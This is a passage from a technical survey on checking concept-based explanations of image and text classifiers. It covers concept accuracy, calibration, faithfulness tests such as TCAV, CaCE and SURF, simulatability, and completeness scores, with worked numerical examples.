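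The same method can estimate a predictor's accuracy. The developer measures how often the predictor agrees with a strong VLM across all the target inputs, then uses the audit to correct that figure. For example, if they agree on 92% of all inputs, but in the audit the predictor agrees with the VLM 7 percentage points more often than with the expert, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The VLM should not be the one that labelled the predictor's training data, because the two would then agree on almost every input, whether or not the prediction was right.

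Poor automatic labels can make the estimate less precise than the gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, and chooses it from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ × (average automatic label) + average of (gold − λ × automatic) on audited inputs.

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary gold estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ keeps its variance no higher than that of the gold estimate.

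Developers can also use these formulas to plan an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses how many gold labels a study needs when the number of automatic labels is fixed. In the example above, a margin of 3 points would require about 390 gold labels with the automatic labels and 800 without them. Developers who treat automatic labels as gold will choose samples that are too small.

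The basic method assumes that the audited inputs come from the same population as the rest. A bias measured on sharp daylight photographs may be wrong for photographs taken at dusk. The method also assumes that the labeller did not train on the audited labels, because its errors on them would then look too small. When there are too few gold labels to set some aside, a developer can use cross-prediction, a related method that uses the same labels for training and correction. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), it gave more precise results than splitting the labels between the two tasks.

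### AUC, calibration and disentanglement

Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common a concept is, so the two measures can rank models differently. When Saralajew and colleagues trained models on per-photograph labels, an ordinary CBM had a concept accuracy of 80.2% and an AUC of 0.64. A model that computed each concept from a small patch of the image had a lower accuracy (74.8%) but a higher AUC (0.70), so it was better at telling birds with a concept from birds without it.

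The developer should report AUC for each concept along with the number of positives used to compute it, since AUC is as unreliable as recall when there are only four positives. AUC does not reveal a misplaced threshold, so the developer also has to check precision and recall at the threshold in use.

**Calibration** matters when users see the probabilities. The developer can check it by grouping audited inputs by predicted probability and using the gold labels to see how often the concept appears in each group. If 50 photographs have a predicted probability of about 80% and only 30 show the concept, the true rate is about 60%, give or take 14 points, so the predictor is overconfident on these inputs. Calibration alone isn't enough. If 2% of photographs show a concept, a predictor that gives every photograph a 2% probability is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish those that show the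 concept from those that don't. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn that a CBM with well-calibrated class predictions can still have unreliable concepts, so each concept needs its own check.

**Disentanglement** is the degree to which each score reflects one concept only. Debole and colleagues train a random forest to predict every gold concept from all the predicted scores, and record how much each score contributes to each prediction. Let *Pᵢⱼ* be the share of score *i*'s total contribution that goes to gold concept *j*. With *k* concepts, the disentanglement of score *i* is

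Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ.

With four concepts, a score that helps predict only one of them gets 1. A "black crown" score that contributes equally to predicting "black crown" and "thin bill" gets 0.5, and one that contributes equally to predicting all four gets 0. CBMs with human labels averaged between 0.74 and 0.99. Models with automatic labels averaged between 0.18 and 0.39, except for VLG-CBM on CUB, which reached 0.60.

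The measure doesn't depend on the concept's name, so a "boat" score that responds only to water gets a perfect 1. It can also penalise correct scores when concepts occur together. The oracle impurity score, which Debole and colleagues also report, allows for this by comparing the contributions with those from a forest trained on the gold labels. Both measures ranked the models largely as AUC did. They are most useful for finding which concepts a model confuses, such as "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" in the face model with LLaVA labels.

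### Concept scores that depend on the species

A predictor can pass an audit by recognising the class and reporting the concepts that usually go with it. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model could reach 100% concept accuracy this way on CUB's species-level labels, without using the parts of the image that show the wings or tail.

They trained the model that uses small patches on species-level labels and found that its strongest evidence lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was mostly using the head, which is distinctive for the species, to "detect" features of the body. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

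A second test works for any image model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how much the concept score fell. In a concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, the score fell by an average of 0.034, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

An audit can expose this shortcut if it includes inputs where the concept and the class do not match. For "black crown", the expert should look for female Wilson's warblers with olive crowns and birds of other species with black ones. These may be rare in a random sample, so the developer should collect them separately and report their results separately. If the predictor marks most of the olive-crowned females as black-crowned, it is recognising the species.

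## Testing whether the explanation matches the model's decisions

A model can detect a concept correctly without using it to choose an output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects red plumage on every cardinal but recognises the species by its crest. To test faithfulness, a developer has to compare the explanation with the model's outputs instead of with gold labels.

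### An important concept that changes nothing

Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 1 if the bird has a crest, the second is 1 if it is red, and each is 0 otherwise. The network's score for "cardinal", *s*, equals the first activation, so colour doesn't affect it. In the source photographs, all the red birds are male cardinals, with activations (1, 1), and every other bird has (0, 0).

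A linear classifier that learns "red plumage" from these photographs has no reason to prefer one activation to the other. It weights them equally, which gives the CAV v = (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity of the cardinal score to the concept is

∇s · v = (1, 0) · (0.71, 0.71) = 0.71.

This is positive for every photograph, so "red plumage" gets a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible. But if someone recolours a cardinal brown and leaves its crest alone, the activations change from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and the cardinal score stays at 1.

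Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, produced this failure in a trained network. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, in a data set where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. It learned to ignore the colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its answer, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the causal concept effect instead:

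CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here *f(x)* is the model's output, and "do" means setting the concept *C* to present or absent while leaving everything else unchanged. The causal effect of colour was zero for the bars, but comparing red bars with green ones would bring the correlation back.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A surrogate test computes an output from the concepts and their stated importances, then compares it with the model's real output. ConceptDistil's fidelity measure works this way. Kumar and Ahuja examined such tests for methods that discover CAVs and give each an importance for each class. They argue that the surrogates in earlier tests were so flexible that they hid bad explanations.

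One of these tests comes from ICE, a method that finds concepts by factorising activations. Its surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them to the network's own final layer. This calculation doesn't use the stated importances, so the result would be the same even if they were entirely wrong. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP, the method behind Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, rebuilds the activations using a small network with about a million learned weights. A reader couldn't do this calculation in their head, so a good result does not show that the explanation leads to the output. Both tests also check only one class per input.

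Kumar and Ahuja's own test, SURF, allows only a weighted sum. For class *i*, the surrogate's output is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ(x),

where *pᵢₖ(x)* is the score of the class's concept *k* and *αᵢₖ* its stated importance. The surrogate has nothing to train. SURF then measures two errors over all *C* classes and averages each over the inputs:

- The **score error** is (1/C) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, where *yᵢ* is the network's raw score for class *i*.
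- The **probability error** is ½ Σᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|, where *qᵢ* and *q̂ᵢ* are the probabilities computed from those scores.

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and the surrogate gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the probability error is ½ (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. Mistakes about unlikely classes can have little effect on this error. When there are many classes, the score error can be low even if the surrogate is wrong about the predicted class.

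Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests on three explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect one copied the network's final layer, with one concept per class. The second replaced its importances with random numbers, and the third also replaced its concept directions, making it completely random. ICE's test still gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score. One version of the ConceptSHAP test gave a lower probability error for the completely random explanation (0.125) than for the perfect one (0.865). SURF ranked all three correctly, with errors of 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 for the one with random importances and 0.883 for the completely random one.

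They went on to compare seven discovery methods on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes of object, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same top class as the network | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

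The first four methods are almost equal when judged by the top class alone. SURF separates them clearly, and even the best one assigns about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. HU-MCD's developers had used a deletion test to show that it was more faithful than MCD, but under SURF it was more faithful only when the methods found few concepts. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that many of the methods do badly because they find each class's concepts using only images of that class, which makes the scores unreliable on other images.

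Some of these errors may come from the scale of the importances. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the network's top class for 97.5% of images. Its probability error was probably so high because the importances, all between 0 and 1, were too small, so the surrogate gave the classes almost equal probabilities. ICE takes its importances from TCAV, whose scores also lie between 0 and 1 and were not designed as multipliers. A developer can multiply all the importances by one fitted constant and repeat the test. If most of the error disappears, the relative importances were roughly right.

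SURF applies only to a network's final layer, because the path from earlier layers to the output is not linear. On the source photographs, it also cannot show that the explanation for the cardinal is false. A surrogate that gives "red plumage" an importance of 0.71 scores every cardinal 1 and every other bird 0, as the network does. To detect the error, one needs either birds that have a crest or red plumage but not both, or an intervention that changes one without the other.

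### Changing a concept and observing the output

Deletion tests remove concepts in order of stated importance and measure how quickly the output falls. ACE greys out the relevant pixels, while CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero. Kumar and Ahuja consider both unreliable. It is unclear which replacement value would remove one concept without affecting others, and the result may be unlike anything the network normally processes.

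In the cardinal example, removing the "red plumage" direction from the activations (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), which removes the crest as well as the colour. The cardinal score falls from 1 to 0, so the test confirms an explanation that recolouring the bird would have refuted.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also produce the expected output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. A fall in the output after a deletion is therefore only moderate evidence for an explanation.

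Editing the input avoids much of this problem if the result still looks natural. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed. For example, a review that praises the lobster but complains about the waiter becomes one that complains about both. The data set contains 15,089 texts, and five people judged the aspects and overall star rating of each.

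The effect of an edit is the model's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original. If a model predicts 4 stars for the original and 2.1 for the version with bad lobster, the effect is −1.9 stars. If the explanation's estimate is −0.5, it is off by 1.4 stars. The published measure compares the estimated and actual effects on the model's scores for all five ratings, by direction, size or both.

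Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a simple baseline on BERT, a language model that they had trained to predict star ratings. The baseline did best overall. It finds a different, real review with the aspects that the rewritten review should have, then subtracts the model's output for the original from the model's output for the review it found. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse, but they also had less information, because their input did not include what the aspect would change to.

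Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a causal graph that specifies which concepts influence which others. To change a concept, they set its new value, updated every concept that depends on it and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same template and author profile. The texts, which average over 300 words, are interviews with nurses, forum posts about symptoms and job applicants' personal statements.

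They also introduced order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.74, and was again a matching method, which looks for similar existing texts, here also written by GPT-4o. Having a language model write the edited text scored 0.49, although this approach had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the reference in CEBaB but not in LIBERTy.

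The two data sets measure different effects. In LIBERTy's job applications, gender influences education and work experience. Changing the gender therefore changes the applicant's education too, so a model's output can change even if it never uses gender. CEBaB's edits hold the other aspects constant, which makes them a better test of whether the model uses the concept itself. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers, comparing each effect with how often the explanations mention the concept.

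Photographs are harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, but such a model can learn the same correlations as the classifier. For example, it may also add a car when it is supposed to add only a bicycle.

A developer can change the concept scores in a CBM directly. Rountree and colleagues did this on CUB, setting each concept in turn to "absent" and recording how much the output changed. In an ordinary CBM with 97.7% concept accuracy, 58.4% of the total change came from concepts that the gold labels already listed as absent. Setting those concepts to zero should have changed almost nothing, so small leftover scores were apparently influencing the choice of species.

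Noisy labels can make explanations match a model's decisions less closely without affecting concept accuracy. Rountree and colleagues trained another model to control a simulated aircraft, with a loss that encouraged it to rely only on the concepts present, such as "climb" or "dive". Those concepts accounted for 97.3% of the effect with clean labels and 71.6% with 10% label noise, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%. With correct labels on only a tenth of the data, the share was still 93.3%. A few correct labels may therefore produce more faithful explanations than many automatic ones.

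### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation should also help its reader anticipate the model. In a simulation test, someone studies the explanation and then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs, including its mistakes. Such studies are expensive with people, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as the readers. The test has three phases:

1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
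2. It sees example texts with the model's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each.
3. It predicts the model's outputs for new texts, without explanations, which could give away the answers.

The score is the share of correct predictions in the last phase. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of positive parts, helped most. Concepts from two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, scored lower than giving no explanation.

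These differences appeared only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, explanations made no clear difference, presumably because GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself.

Some of the same researchers later found problems with both versions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced the earlier ranking with newer readers. But with real class names, a reader that saw neither examples nor explanations still scored above 0.7 on several data sets. In one comparison, two methods both scored 0.712, although one method's concept for "dentist" was described by words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other's was about professors and scholarship.

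When class names are hidden, an explanation can score well by revealing them. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation designed to tell the reader nothing about how the model decides. It gives the predicted class as its only concept, so Class_0 is explained by "surgeon", and it beat every real method.

They recommend including this baseline in every such test and using more texts on which the model is wrong. On those texts, a reader that just solves the task will fail to predict the model's decisions. Stronger language models may make the problem worse because they can solve more tasks without help. There is also no proof that human readers would rank the explanations in the same order, so a developer whose users are fraud analysts should run at least a small test with analysts.

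### What the tests need on target inputs

Most of these tests run on target inputs without concept labels:

| Test | What it needs for each target input | Concept labels? |
|---|---|---|
| SURF | Final-layer activations and the model's output | No |
| Deleting a concept from the activations | Activations, and the ability to run the remaining layers | No |
| Editing the input | A version in which only one concept differs | Yes, or a person to check the edit |
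| Simulation | The model's output and a reader | No |

The three tests that need no concept labels do not check what the concepts mean. If a direction called "boat" detects water and the model relies on water, the explanation can pass all three even though the concept is misnamed. Finding that error still requires a gold audit.

A developer should run the tests on the target inputs, because the results can differ there. Suppose the cardinal network is used in a reserve with scarlet tanagers, which are red but have no crest. Their activations are (0, 1), so the network gives them a cardinal score of 0, while the surrogate based on "red plumage" gives 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. A female cardinal, which is brown with a crest, also gets 0.5 from the surrogate but 1 from the network. The explanation had no error on the source photographs but is off by 0.5 for both of these birds, and the developer can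 use SURF to detect this without labelling any crests.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear surrogate built to imitate a neural network that predicted real Californian house prices. The surrogate was trained only on homes in the middle 80% of incomes. For the richest tenth, the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, but the surrogate's rose only from about 0.72 to 0.84. Anyone relying on the surrogate would have missed much of the increase in the network's error.

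A shift can also change which directions in activation space matter. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied this in language models. They find the few directions that contain most of the activations' squared length on the target texts and compare them with the directions that the concepts cover. The faithfulness gap is

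Δ = ‖Π_target − Π_concepts‖,

where each Π projects activations onto one set of directions. With a single direction in each set and an angle of 30 degrees between them, Δ is √2 × sin 30° = 0.71. The concepts then miss 25% of the squared length of any activation along the target direction.

Lim and colleagues use unlabelled target texts to reduce the gap. They rotate the concept directions towards those of the target texts and refit them, while keeping each text's original concept scores. This method matched or outperformed retraining on the target texts in tests of how well the concepts accounted for the model's outputs. The researchers warn that a concept's meaning can change even if its scores do not. The gap is only a proxy for faithfulness, because the largest activations do not necessarily determine the output.

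### Building faithfulness into the model

Instead of testing an explanation afterwards, a developer can build a model whose output is the sum of its concepts' contributions. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this with B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. They insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers, and the rest of the network receives only the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts. For any image, the score for a class is then exactly

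score = Σₖ contribution of concept k.

In one photograph of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The equation needs no concept labels and holds on every input, including those from a new reserve. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the scores fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by earlier measures of importance.

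A concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because the effective weights change with the input. Consider a simplified B-cos layer that multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by the cosine between the inputs and the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and two concepts that both score 1, the contributions are 0.59 and 0.79 and the output is 1.39. Removing the second concept lowers the output to 0.36, a fall of 1.03, compared with its contribution of 0.79. Users therefore need an intervention test to find out what would have happened without a concept.

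FaCT reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without concepts. A larger drawback for many developers is that the method cannot explain an ordinary network already in use, because every layer has to be of the B-cos type. The concepts also start without names, and when the researchers named some of them automatically with CLIP, a concept that responded to basketball players' limbs was named "flexible". The concept's contribution to the score is exact, but a user would learn little from that name about what the model detected.

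## Testing whether the concepts are complete

An explanation can list concepts that the model detects correctly and uses, but still leave out something that determines the output. For example, if a network distinguishes Wilson's warblers from goldfinches by the beak, "yellow belly" and "black crown" can't explain how it does so. Completeness measures how much of the model's behaviour the listed concepts account for together, and developers can measure it on target inputs without labels.

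### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues split a trained network at one layer. The lower layers turn an input *x* into activations, and the upper layers, *h*, turn the activations into a class. To get the concept scores *v(x)*, they compare the activations for each part of the input, such as a patch of a photograph, with every concept vector and set low similarities to zero. A mapping *g* then converts the scores back into activations, which *h* processes as usual. The completeness score is

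η = (best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance),

where "best" means the highest accuracy that any mapping *g* can achieve. Suppose the model is right on 90% of inputs, guessing is right on 10%, and the concept scores alone allow 74%. The completeness score is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they allow the same accuracy as the full activations.

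In practice *g* has to be learned. Yeh and colleagues trained a small network with 500 hidden units for this and kept *h* frozen. Keeping *h* ties the result to the model that needs explaining, whereas a new classifier trained directly on the concept scores would show only how well the concepts predict the class. If training doesn't find the best *g*, the measured score will be too low.

Completeness is a property of the whole list of concepts. In the two-concept version of Yeh and colleagues' odd-number example, the output is 1 when exactly one concept is present (exclusive or, XOR). With both concepts on the list, η = 1. Removing either one reduces accuracy to chance, so η = 0.

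Yeh and colleagues also searched for concept vectors that maximise completeness, adding a term that favours distinct vectors, each with example patches that look alike. They tested the method on images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. Users identified all five from the example patches, compared with an average of 2.75 to 3.9 for four other discovery methods. Only eight people tested each method, but the result suggests that completeness can help to find the right concepts when combined with something that keeps them recognisable.

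### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, gives each concept a share of the completeness score. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For concept *i* in a list of *m* concepts, the share is

sᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other concepts. This amounts to adding the concepts in every possible order and averaging how much the score rises when concept *i* joins.

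Suppose "yellow belly" alone has a completeness of 0.50, "black crown" alone has 0.40, and the two together have 0.80:

| Order | Added by "yellow belly" | Added by "black crown" |
|---|---|---|
| Belly first | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Crown first | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The shares add up to 0.80. In the XOR example, each concept adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5. The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the whole score, treats interchangeable concepts equally, gives nothing to a concept that never changes the score, and gives each concept the sum of its shares when two completeness scores are added. But the number of sets doubles with each added concept. A list of 53 animal concepts has about nine quadrillion sets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares by regression.

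A concept with a larger share can have a smaller effect on the output. In a classifier of film reviews, four discovered concepts had a joint completeness of 0.97. One, typified by words such as "worst" and "awful", had a share of 0.280, and another, typified by "not" and "doesn't", had 0.306. Adding phrases from the first to the reviews lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first misses.

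### A formula for one yes-or-no concept

With a single yes-or-no concept there is no need to train *g*. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derived a formula for models with two outputs, +1 and −1. They replace the task labels with the model's own predictions, because the true answer is irrelevant to how a concept relates to the model. The best achievable agreement with the model is

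½ + ½ Σ |average output when c = ℓ| × P(c = ℓ),

where ℓ takes the values "present" and "absent".

Suppose a concept is present in 40% of inputs, and the model gives 90% of these a positive output. Of the other 60%, it gives 20% a positive output. The average output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when the concept is present and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 when it is absent, so the formula gives

½ + ½ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84.

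The best rule is to guess "positive" when the concept is present and "negative" when it is absent. The first guess is right for 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of all inputs and the second for 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, for a total accuracy of 84%.

The agreement before correcting for chance is 0.84. The model's accuracy against its own predictions is 1, and chance is 50%, so the completeness score is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

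The value used for chance matters when one output is rare. If a model flags 2% of payments as fraud, always guessing "not fraud" agrees with it 98% of the time. If chance is set at 50%, a concept unrelated to the output would have a completeness of 0.96. The developer should instead set chance to the share of the most common output, 98%, which gives the concept a completeness of 0.

With several yes-or-no concepts, the same reasoning gives the model's most frequent output as the guess for each combination. But 20 concepts have more than a million combinations, most of which will never occur in the data, so longer lists need a learned *g*.

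Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for an output, while TCAV is closer to measuring whether it is necessary. Being a Persian cat is sufficient for the output "feline" but not necessary, because lions are feline too. Their result for TCAV applies only to the last layer, to a version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities, and to classifiers that meet a strict condition. It still helps explain why a list of concepts with high TCAV scores can be far from complete.

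### When the parts must add up to the whole

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, use "completeness" for a different property. In their method, the contributions of the concepts and a remainder must add up to the model's output. A concept can span several directions in activation space, and the remainder is whatever part of the space the concepts do not cover. At the last layer, a class score is *w · a* plus a constant, where *a* stands for the activations and *w* for the class's weights. Splitting the activations into one part per concept and a rest gives

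w · a = w · a₁ + … + w · aₖ + w · a_rest.

This equation holds for every input, however poor the concepts are, because the remainder absorbs whatever they miss. The informative quantity is therefore the size of the remainder. Vielhaben and colleagues measure it with the score

1 − ‖w_rest‖² / ‖w‖²,

where *w_rest* is the part of the class's weights that lies outside the concepts.

Suppose there are three activations with weights (2, 2, 1), and the concepts cover the first two. The score is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. For a photograph with activations (1, 0, 3), the concepts contribute 2 to the class score and the remainder contributes 3, so 60% of this output is unexplained. The score of 0.89 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every data set and can't reveal a shift. To test transfer, a developer has to compare the remainder's contributions on the source data and the target inputs.

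Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that people can find MCD's concepts hard to understand, so they build theirs from image segments. Kumar and Ahuja object to the remainder itself, because a developer cannot show it to a user as part of an explanation. That is a good reason not to call the explanation complete, but reporting the remainder's size at least lets the user see how much is missing.

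Kůr and colleagues use "model completeness" for Yeh and colleagues' property and "attribution completeness" for the property that the concepts' contributions add up to the model's output. The XOR model has model completeness because its two concepts determine every output, but it doesn't necessarily have attribution completeness. When both concepts are present, the output is 0, and removing either one raises it to 1. If a concept's contribution is the output minus the output without that concept, each concept contributes −1, so the contributions add up to −2 instead of 0.

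Kůr and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which needs no labels, on the error in recovering the outputs from the concept scores. If a decoder rebuilds the activations from the concept scores, and the upper layers never magnify a change in the activations by more than a factor *L*, the output error is at most *L* times the error in rebuilding the activations. With *L* = 2 and a rebuilding error of 0.1 on the target inputs, the output error is at most 0.2. In a deep network, *L* can be so large that the bound is useless. A large rebuilding error can also be harmless, since it may affect only activations that the output hardly depends on.

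### Measuring completeness on target inputs

Yeh and colleagues' original score requires task labels, which the target inputs may lack. It can also reward concepts for leading to the right answer where the model is wrong. Using the model's predictions as the labels, as Feng and colleagues do, solves both problems. The score becomes

completeness = (agreement with the model − chance) / (1 − chance).

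A developer can then train *g* on the source data and measure completeness on other source inputs. They can next repeat the measurement on the target inputs, first with *g* fixed and then with *g* refitted on a separate sample of target inputs.

| With *g* fixed | With *g* refitted | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| As on the source data | As on the source data | The concepts account for the outputs in the same way |
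| Lower | As on the source data | The scores still determine the outputs, but the relation between them has changed |
| Lower | Lower | The scores lack something that the model uses on the target inputs |

Refitting *g* can repair some drops. Suppose "yellow belly" scores 0.8 in daylight when present and 0.2 when absent, and *g* has learned to separate the two at 0.5. At dusk the scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the fixed *g* treats every belly as not yellow. A refitted *g* separates them at 0.25 and recovers the outputs. The scores still contain the information, but a user who reads 0.4 as "probably absent" would misunderstand the explanation.

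Refitting *g* does not help if a concept is missing. Suppose the source data contain Wilson's warblers and birds with neither a yellow belly nor a black crown. The concepts "yellow belly" and "black crown" are then complete on the source data. Suppose also that the target inputs are male Wilson's warblers and male goldfinches in equal numbers, which the network distinguishes by the beak. Both species have a yellow belly and a black crown, so no *g* can exceed 50% accuracy, and completeness falls from 1 to 0.

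Poor detection can cause the same pattern. If "thick beak" is on the list but its score no longer responds to beaks in dark photographs, the information is missing, as if the concept had never been listed. To distinguish the two cases, the developer can replace the predicted concepts with gold labels on a small target sample and measure completeness again. If completeness recovers, the list was adequate and the concept predictor caused the drop.

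Small differences between these scores can be due to sampling error. With 1,000 test inputs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. If chance agreement is 50%, correcting for it doubles this margin to 0.05 on the completeness scale. The developer should also train both versions of *g* on the same number of inputs and recompute chance agreement for each data set. If the model puts nearly all target inputs into one class, the concepts have little variation to explain and the score becomes unstable.

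### One classifier for both sets

Refitting can also make a false explanation look complete. Suppose a network recognises waterbirds by their webbed feet, but the only concept on the list is "water". On the Waterbirds source photographs, where the background always matches the bird, the completeness is 1. On the target photographs, where the backgrounds are swapped, the fixed *g* is wrong every time, so the completeness is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. The refitted *g* learns the opposite rule and brings the completeness back to 1, although the network never used the water.

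For CONDA, their adaptation method, Choi and colleagues adopt a definition under which a set of concepts is complete if a single classifier on the concept scores can serve both the source and the target domain. "Water" alone is incomplete, because any rule based on it is right for only half of an equal mixture of the two domains. Adding "webbed feet" would make the set complete. CONDA's residual concepts are meant to fill such gaps.

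The formal definition requires only that the classifier's predictions have the same distribution in both domains, so even a classifier that always answers "waterbird" satisfies it. A practical test must therefore also check that the classifier agrees with the model. The developer can train one *g* on source and target inputs together and compare it with the two trained separately. If the joint *g* does much worse, either the outputs depend on something the concepts don't capture, or the scores have changed too much for one rule to fit both domains. In the dusk example, a joint *g* still works because a cut-off of 0.3 separates the scores in both kinds of light.

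Concepts chosen for their predictive power on the source data may not work on the target inputs. Choi and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on concepts learned with Yeh and colleagues' method. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45.0% when the backgrounds changed and the classifier stayed fixed. On Metashift, where cats and dogs appear in new surroundings, it fell only from 97.2% to 90.5%. They measured accuracy against the true classes and trained the classifier on source data alone, so the Waterbirds result doesn't show whether one classifier could have worked on both domains.

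### What a high score can hide

Meaningless concepts can be nearly complete, because enough random directions preserve most of the information in the activations. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under strict assumptions, the principal components of the activations (the directions in which they vary most) maximise a version of the completeness score, although these directions need not mean anything to people. They suggest that a high score with incoherent concepts may mean that the network relies on features people cannot easily describe.

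Completeness therefore needs the same control as task accuracy. If the named concepts have a completeness of 0.85 and the same number of random directions have 0.80, little of the score can be attributed to the choice of concepts.

A flexible *g* can combine the concept scores in ways that no reader could follow. Kumar and Ahuja raise the same objection to complex surrogates. In their sanity check, a completely random explanation scored higher than a perfect one on one version of the completeness test. The perfect explanation's low score looks like a training failure, because its concepts were copied from the network's final layer and a suitable *g* should therefore exist. Their test also gave *g* the concept scores for one class at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues' *g* receives all the scores at once. These problems make the experiment weaker evidence against the original score, but it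 still shows that a learned *g* can rate a bad explanation too high and a good one too low.

One response is to use a linear *g*, which Yeh and colleagues' definition allows. This still allows non-linear combinations of concepts, because the model's own upper layers remain in place and can compute them. In the XOR example, *g* only has to pass the two concepts to those layers. If a linear *g* gives a completeness of 0.50 and a two-layer network gives 0.90, the developer should report both, because the difference depends on a calculation that the explanation doesn't show.

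*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) raises a related objection to a version of the score based on information instead of accuracy. Some models pass extra information to the final step through a side channel alongside the concepts. If that information derives from the concepts, the score can be 1 even when the side channel encodes it in an uninterpretable form.

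An average over all inputs can hide where the explanation fails. Suppose a model flags 20 of 1,000 payments, and the concepts recover its decision for 970 of the 980 unflagged payments but only 5 of the 20 flagged ones. Agreement is 97.5%, but an analyst would have an adequate explanation for only a quarter of the flagged payments. Yeh and colleagues define a separate completeness score for each class, keeping *g* fixed so that it cannot fit one class better by fitting the others worse.

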